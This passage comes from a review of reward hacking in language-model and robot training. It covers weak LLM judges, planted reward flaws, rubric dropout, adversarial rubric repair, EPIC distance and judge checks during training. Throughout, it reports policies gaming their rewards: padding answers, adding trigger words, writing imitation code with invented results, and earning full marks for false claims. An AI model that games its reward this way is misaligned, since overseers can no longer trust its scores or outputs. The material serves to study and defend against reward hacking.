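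| Training judge | Medical questions, start to end | Science questions, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of medical criteria. That figure isn't directly comparable with the exploitation rate, which covers only new credits and counts only unanimous rejections. But although the judge looked tolerable before the policy was trained, it ended up giving most of its new credit for things the policy hadn't done. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

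On the medical test HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The other policy kept improving until the end.

### Meeting the wording and missing the point

GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into three groups. The examples here are invented, and continue the rubric for cleaning up a broken wine glass:

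| The judge's mistake | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | Says to wear gloves and closed shoes | Mentions only gloves |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Explains why the pieces need wrapping | Says to wrap them but gives no reason |
| Accepting something merely related | 29.4% | Says to wipe the floor with a damp cloth | Says to clean the floor carefully |

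The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was almost the same. The mix also stayed nearly constant during training. Splitting "gloves and closed shoes" into two criteria should help with the first group of mistakes, because the better-written description makes the judge's work easier.

An answer can also meet every criterion and still be bad. Suppose a policy's answer about the broken glass satisfies the whole rubric but also says that children can safely run about barefoot straight away. If no criterion penalises false statements, even a judge that applies the rubric without error will give it full marks.

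Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of this even with the strong judge. They asked the panel to compare answers from before and after training on the medical questions. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

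The balance of criteria in the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for including particular content accounted for 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that require correctness or forbid something accounted for 8.6%. During training, answers went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind they satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This is a correlation, and the researchers didn't test whether changing the balance of the rubrics would fix the problem.

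The stronger judge still reduced the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science. But HealthBench scores kept rising with this judge even though overall quality still fell, so a rising score on one set of rubrics is weak evidence that answers are improving in ways the rubrics don't cover.

One proposed warning sign needs no panel. A developer shows the policy the rubric, has it write ten answers per question, and compares how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks unprompted. With the weak judge, this progress stalled or reversed midway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The training judge's own scores gave no such warning. A developer can use the sign to decide when to stop training,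 but it probably can't detect what the rubric leaves out, since it treats the rubric as the standard.

### Planting a known flaw

A real judge has many flaws at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in June, therefore added a flaw of their own:

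reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the answer has a chosen irrelevant feature and 0 if not. The feature was certain words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a particular layout. Qwen3.5-27B both gave the rubric score and checked for the feature. The gap between the two rewards is at most 0.5 and directly measures how much the policy has come to rely on the bonus.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of questions, one on instruction following and one on health. Six of the eight policies learned to exploit the bonus, and their full reward kept rising while their rubric score levelled off or fell. The other two policies, trained with blessings on instruction following and with the special layout on health, never took up the feature, perhaps because it was too rare in their answers to begin with.

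Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. It tended to begin sooner if, early in training, the feature already appeared about as often in good answers as in poor ones. In the instruction-following runs, the odds that a good answer contained the special words were 1.09 times the odds for a poor answer, and exploitation began at step 116. For self-praise, the odds ratio was 0.53, and exploitation began at step 478. A flaw that accompanies good answers is therefore likely to appear first, and it would also be the hardest for a developer to notice.

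Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly, except with the special layout. When asked directly for that layout, the policy produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A more capable policy might have exploited the layout faster.

| Training on health questions | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| Rubric score only | 47.4 |
| With bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
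| With bonus for blessings | 43.2 |
| With bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

Two of the policies that exploited their bonus still ended up slightly better than the original model, so a policy can really improve while hacking its reward. The experiment is good evidence about how a policy finds a flaw, but it can't show how common such flaws are in ordinary judges or how far the rubric score itself would differ from an independent judge's.

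### Dropping criteria at random

One remedy is to make each criterion a less reliable source of reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (August 2026) begin by observing that many rubrics repeat generic criteria such as "well-organized". A policy can satisfy that criterion on thousands of questions by opening every answer with a tidy list, whatever the list contains.

In one study, models were trained on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, regraded answers to questions from other sources. In the medical run without any remedy, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. By the end of the science run, every answer reached the length limit, and many consisted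 largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

Strictness alone would make Claude's scores lower throughout, but it wouldn't make them fall while the other judge's rose. Part of the fall could still be due to errors by Claude that changed along with the policy's style.

Rubric Dropout removes a random fraction f of the criteria at each training step and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all answers to a question with the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. The policy is always tested on full rubrics.

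The effect is easiest to see in an answer's lead over the average answer to the same question. If criterion k contributes dₖ to the lead, and the computer drops each criterion independently, then

average lead = (1 − f) × Σ dₖ

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × Σ dₖ²

With f = 0.5, an answer whose 4-point lead comes from one criterion leads by 4 points half of the time and by 0 otherwise, so its lead averages 2 with a standard deviation of 2. If four criteria provide 1 point each, the average is still 2, but the standard deviation is only 1. An answer that is good in several ways is therefore rewarded more reliably than one that exploits a single criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

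These are Claude's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600:

| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion parameters, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion parameters, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
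| 1.7 billion parameters, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped at least a little in every row and added no calls to the judge. It slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In the larger science runs, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The run without dropout peaked at 67.5, so stopping it there would have beaten the late averages of both dropout runs by about ten points. But finding that peak requires a better judge, which dropout is meant to make unnecessary.

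The fraction of criteria dropped also matters. Dropping about 60% in the medical run gave a slightly worse result than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough. Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Dropping criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria all require a clear structure and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block improved the results further in both subjects and at every model size.

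Dropout cannot make up for a missing criterion. A rubric that never mentions false statements won't penalise them, whichever criteria the computer removes.

### Attacking the rubric first

Another remedy looks for missing criteria before training begins. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, published in October, give the example of a rubric for a question about the capital of France. It checks that the answer names Paris, so an answer that names Paris and places it in Asia gets full marks. Their method, RubricArmor, uses language models to find such answers and revise the rubric:

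1. A model writes a rubric from the question.
2. An attacker writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but has a serious fault, and names the fault.
3. A verifier checks that the answer gets full marks. A quality judge checks that the fault is real and makes the answer substantially worse.
4. A repair model revises the rubric. The verifier confirms that the bad answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria are still intact.
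5. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row bring no accepted change.

Each criterion must also check only one thing, which should reduce the judge's habit of accepting half of a double requirement.

The researchers first tested how often the rubrics gave the better of two answers a higher score. On average over nine sets of questions, rubrics written directly from the question did this 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. The average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66 on one benchmark, so the revisions mostly improved existing criteria rather than adding new ones.

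Having the attacker write out a deliberately bad answer was important. Accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible faults and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate faults. An attacker that only lists possible faults may cause the repair model to add criteria that penalise good answers.

The team then trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 questions. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. These are the policies' win rates on AlpacaEval, corrected for length:

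| Policy | Before training | Direct rubrics | Best earlier method overall | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 31.9% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 42.4% |

The advantage is small for the strongest policy, and the evidence about reward hacking is indirect. The policies did well after corrections for length and formatting, which policies often exploit, but the researchers didn't track the gap between the training judge and an independent one during training.

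The method needs many model calls for each question. The researchers also acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can end up in the rubric. In the main experiments, one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, served as the attacker, the quality judge, the repair model and the reviewer, so a fault it doesn't detect can remain after every round.

### Do preference-trained reward models fare better?

The closest direct comparison is the 2025 study of checklists, in which neither checklists nor preference-trained reward models did better on every test. But the policy trained on a fixed set of answer pairs, so it couldn't keep generating new answers and learning which ones earned high rewards without being good. The study therefore shows which reward produced more useful training data, but provides little evidence about which would keep working longer under heavy training.

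The rubric experiments of 2026 tested policies trained hard on rewards given in words, but they compared rubric judges and remedies with each other, not with a preference-trained reward model. In their work on Rubric Dropout, Yang and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in true quality with learned reward models in 2023. Because the separate experiments used different policies and measures, they don't show which kind of reward fails sooner or does more damage.

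In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that both kinds of reward reduce many human concerns to one number. Very different answers can therefore get the same score, and training favours whichever is easiest to produce. A reward model trained on people's choices may learn to score an authoritative tone highly because people often approved of it. An LLM judge has blind spots from its own training. Even a program that checks final answers will accept a correct guess with invented reasoning. This is a general argument, not an experimental result, but the feeding robot that learned to move its spoon behind the patient's head shows that comparisons alone don't prevent reward hacking.

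Once a developer has found a fault in the reward, a rubric is usually easier to fix than a preference-trained reward model. The rubric may need only one more criterion, while the reward model would normally need new comparisons that show the fault, followed by more training.

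## How can a reward be tested before a policy is trained on it?

Testing a reward by training a policy on it and watching the result is slow, and on a real robot it can break things. The result is also ambiguous, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. A policy may fail because of the training algorithm rather than the reward, and it may succeed even though the reward is wrong about situations that never came up. Suppose the plate robot's owner wants plates in the sink or, failing that, on the counter, but the reward ranks the floor above the counter. The reward will look fine as long as the robot can take every plate to the sink, but when the sink is full, the robot will put plates on the floor.

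Researchers can test a reward before training a policy by comparing it with something people trust. Simulated benchmarks often come with a true reward. Elsewhere, people have to label a sample of states or attempts, and researchers measure how well the reward agrees with the labels. RoboRewardBench uses progress scores for whole attempts. Rocamonde and colleagues used pictures of their humanoid that a person had marked as showing the goal or not. Researchers can reuse the same labels for every new version of the reward, whereas someone has to watch each newly trained policy.

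The choice of measure also matters, because a reward that is always one point too high has a large average error even though it ranks every attempt correctly. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used to evaluate EARS, depends only on the order. It is Kendall's τ between two rankings of the same attempts, all starting from the same state.

### EPIC distance

Two rewards can give very different numbers and still favour the same behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does adding γφ(s′) − φ(s), the kind of progress bonus that Xu and colleagues used for their robot. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC distance to ignore such differences:

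1. The computer adjusts both rewards to remove any bonus of this form and any constant added to every step.
2. It takes a sample of transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards.
3. It converts the correlation into a distance, D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

A correlation of 0.9 gives √(0.1/2) ≈ 0.22. Perfect agreement gives 0, unrelated rewards give 0.71, and exactly opposite ones give 1. The adjustment in the first step is

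C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters S, A and S′ stand for randomly drawn states and actions. A progress bonus that raises the reward for arriving in s′ lowers the reward for leaving it again, so the added terms cancel the bonus.

Removing constants from a reward is safe only if attempts don't end early. In Robometer's bowl experiment, for example, subtracting 1 from the reward at every step kept the robot from waiting.

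For a goal like kneeling, the reward depends only on the state reached, and the EPIC distance depends only on the correlation between CLIP's scores and the human labels (1 for kneeling, 0 for not). Suppose CLIP gives two pictures of kneeling 0.30 and 0.27, and two pictures without kneeling 0.24 and 0.21. The scores separate the two groups perfectly, but the correlation is 0.89 rather than 1, and the distance is 0.23 rather than 0, because the labels have only two values and the scores have four.

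In Rocamonde and colleagues' experiments, the distance shrank smoothly, nearly in proportion to the logarithm of CLIP's size, and did not indicate the model size at which the success rate at kneeling would jump from 0% to 100%.

### A place the sample misses

Gleave and colleagues also tested EPIC in a simulated maze, where a point has to get round a wall to a goal. They measured the distance from the true reward to several others, first on transitions from random movement and then on a mixture of random and expert movement. They also trained policies on each reward and measured the true return, where higher is better:

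| Reward | Distance, random movement | Distance, mixture | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states only) | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Learned rewards with smaller distances led to better policies. The researchers built the Mirage reward to defeat the test. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, so Mirage looked better than any of the learned rewards. The mixture of expert and random movement revealed the flaw, because the expert movement led round the wall and the random movement then strayed from the goal.

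EPIC does come with a guarantee. The true return lost by following the best policy for the wrong reward is at most

16 × K × (size of the true reward) × D / (1 − γ)

K has to be large if the best policies often visit transitions that are rare in the sample, as with Mirage. Even with ideal coverage (K = 1), the limit is loose. If the true reward is always 1 or −1 and γ is 0.99, a distance of 0.22 limits the loss to about 350, but the returns of any two policies in such a task differ by at most 200.

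Later work found deeper problems with EPIC. *STARC* (2023) proves that two rewards can be close under any distance of EPIC's type even though the best policy for one is the worst possible for the other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC's adjustment can require evaluating a learned reward on transitions unlike any in its training data. For example, pairing states at random might produce a transition in which a plate jumps from the table to the sink, and the reward model's output for that transition means very little.

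### How small would the average error have to be?

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, calculate how accurate a reward model must be to guarantee a good policy. The guarantee holds if the average error, as a fraction of the reward's range, is below

(1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × p × L

Here p is the share of the data taken up by the rarest combination of state and action, and L is the largest acceptable loss, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. The product of the factors before p is at most 0.71. If the rarest combination makes up a millionth of the data and L is 10%, the average error has to be below 0.00000007, which no practical test could confirm.

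Conversely, if a bad policy stays within situations that make up a smaller share of the data than the permitted error, a reward model can pass the test and still give that policy the highest reward. In a blog post about the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that answers dangerous questions with a cat emoji in place of every space. Such answers hardly occur in the data, so a reward model could score them highly with almost no effect on its average error. Penalising the policy for moving far from its starting behaviour, as developers of language models commonly do, doesn't remove the problem.

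This is a worst-case analysis. It proves that a harmful reward model could pass, not that ordinary training is likely to produce one.

### Errors a policy can repeat

In their October review, *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) compare 58 studies of faulty rewards in language model training. Most of these rewards came from automatic checkers that compare a final answer with a key or run a program against tests. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the pattern of errors affects the outcome more than their frequency. Random errors usually just delay learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger may stop progress or destroy abilities the model already had.

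Their starkest figures come from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, who trained a small Qwen model on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They planted one fault at a time in an otherwise perfect checker:

| Fault in the checker | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% |
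| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

The model put "Certainly" before mostly sound working, but with "python" it learned to write imitation code followed by an invented result. This could happen even if hardly any of the untrained model's answers contained the word, so the checker could have had a very low error rate when tested on those answers.

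When the "python" fault fired only half the time, the model learned almost normally and didn't exploit it. When it fired 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. This may be because a wrong answer with the trigger earns only 0.5 or 0.8 on average, while a model that has learned the sums earns about 0.86 by answering correctly. Only a fault that fires every time is worth more than that. Rubric Dropout also makes each criterion count only part of the time, though its paper explains the benefit differently.

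Two further results show the limits of measuring a checker's error rate. The researchers changed the checker that accepted near misses to accept only those on one side of the right answer. It made fewer mistakes, but the policies trained on it did worse, apparently because they learned to guess consistently too high or too low. In another run, the researchers started from a model already trained to follow instructions. This model never wrote "python", so the fault that had ruined the other model did no harm, and a test of the checker alone couldn't have predicted both outcomes.

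The exact figures won't apply to a VLM evaluating a robot or a judge grading an essay. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. But errors that a policy can reach and repeat probably matter in those settings too. Gupta and Joshi describe an LLM judge that tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning. During training, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". They also stress that a rubric can be wrong, so developers need to test the judge and the rubric separately.

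### Right choices for the wrong reasons

When an LLM judge explains its choices, its explanations can be tested too. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges that picked the better answer about equally often on a standard benchmark, Qwen3-14B (87.9%) and RRM-32B (88.5%). They then trained the same small model with each judge. The reward rose in both runs, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

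The judges' explanations differed more than their choices. In one of the paper's examples, someone has frozen during a presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer but cites that answer's bullet points as the reason. A policy trained with that judge may learn to write bullet points. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare each explanation with a reference explanation. When Qwen3-14B chose correctly, its reasons failed to match the reference 20.1% of the time, compared with 36.7% for RRM-32B.

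This test takes few resources to run before training, but two judges are a small sample. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations, and the reason a judge gives may not be what determined its choice.

### Attacking a rubric before using it

A more direct test is to look for a bad answer that gets a high score. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, published in September, do this for rubrics written by language models. Their benchmark has 169 tasks in which a question demands a conclusion that the supplied documents can't support, so an honest answer has to point this out. Another 48 questions look similar but do have answers, which helps to identify rubrics that simply reward refusing. Each test has four stages:

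1. A language model writes a rubric from the question and the documents. Its instructions don't mention that the question may be unanswerable.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses the rubric to score this answer and an honest one prepared in advance.
4. An "oracle", also Claude Opus 5, checks the attacker's answer against a certificate, which lists the claims that the documents do and don't permit.

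The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one. One task was to give a single percentage for the chance that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents contain no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about patients in hospital. One generated rubric had a criterion that treated the lack of trials as a probability of zero and gave full marks for "0.0%". The attacker gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100. The honest answer, which explained that the documents give no such probability, scored 36.

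On the 150 tasks that all 11 rubric-writing models attempted, the share of exploited rubrics ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. The share ranged from 36% to 98% on 45 harder tasks, which the researchers had selected because at least two of three reference models failed on them. Rubrics that followed the certificates were never exploited on these 45 tasks, so good rubrics were possible. Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5, though the smaller change could be chance.

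If one rubric written by a model passes, a developer can't assume that the model's other rubrics are safe. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 tasks, and in 27 tasks some of the six were exploited and others weren't.

The percentages also depend heavily on the oracle, the model that checks the certificates. When Qin and colleagues changed only the oracle and kept 45 rubrics, attacks and scores fixed, the exploitation rate was 33.3% with Opus 5, 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The benchmark is therefore better at finding faulty rubrics than at measuring how common they are. Nobody trained a policy on these rubrics. An attacker that can read the rubric may find faults that a policy would never reach by trial and error, and a policy with millions of attempts may find faults that the attacker missed.

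### Checks that continue during training

A policy's behaviour changes during training, so its reward needs testing on the new behaviour too. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the judge's false positives and missed successes on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the reward. If the reward keeps rising while an independent judge's score falls, the developer has good reason to stop.

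The independent judge can also supply some of the rewards. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker at regular intervals during training. Using it once every ten steps was enough to rescue most stalled runs, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the model usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. Independent judges can also be exploited. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained with one judge also learned to fool the stronger judge meant to check them.

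People should watch some attempts themselves, starting with those that score highest, because false positives are found among them. Suppose 200 of 10,000 attempts get full marks, and 20 of those are failures. Someone who watches 50 attempts picked at random from all 10,000 has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the 20. Picking the 50 at random from the 200 top scorers raises the chance above 99%. The reviewer may need a second camera angle, because a failure that looks like a success to the judge on video can look like one to a person too.

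Some cases need the owner's judgment. If the highest-scoring videos show the robot pushing the wine glasses aside to reach the plates, a reviewer can't tell whether the owner would accept that. The developer should ask the owner, add the answer to the description, and test the reward again, because new wording can introduce new faults.
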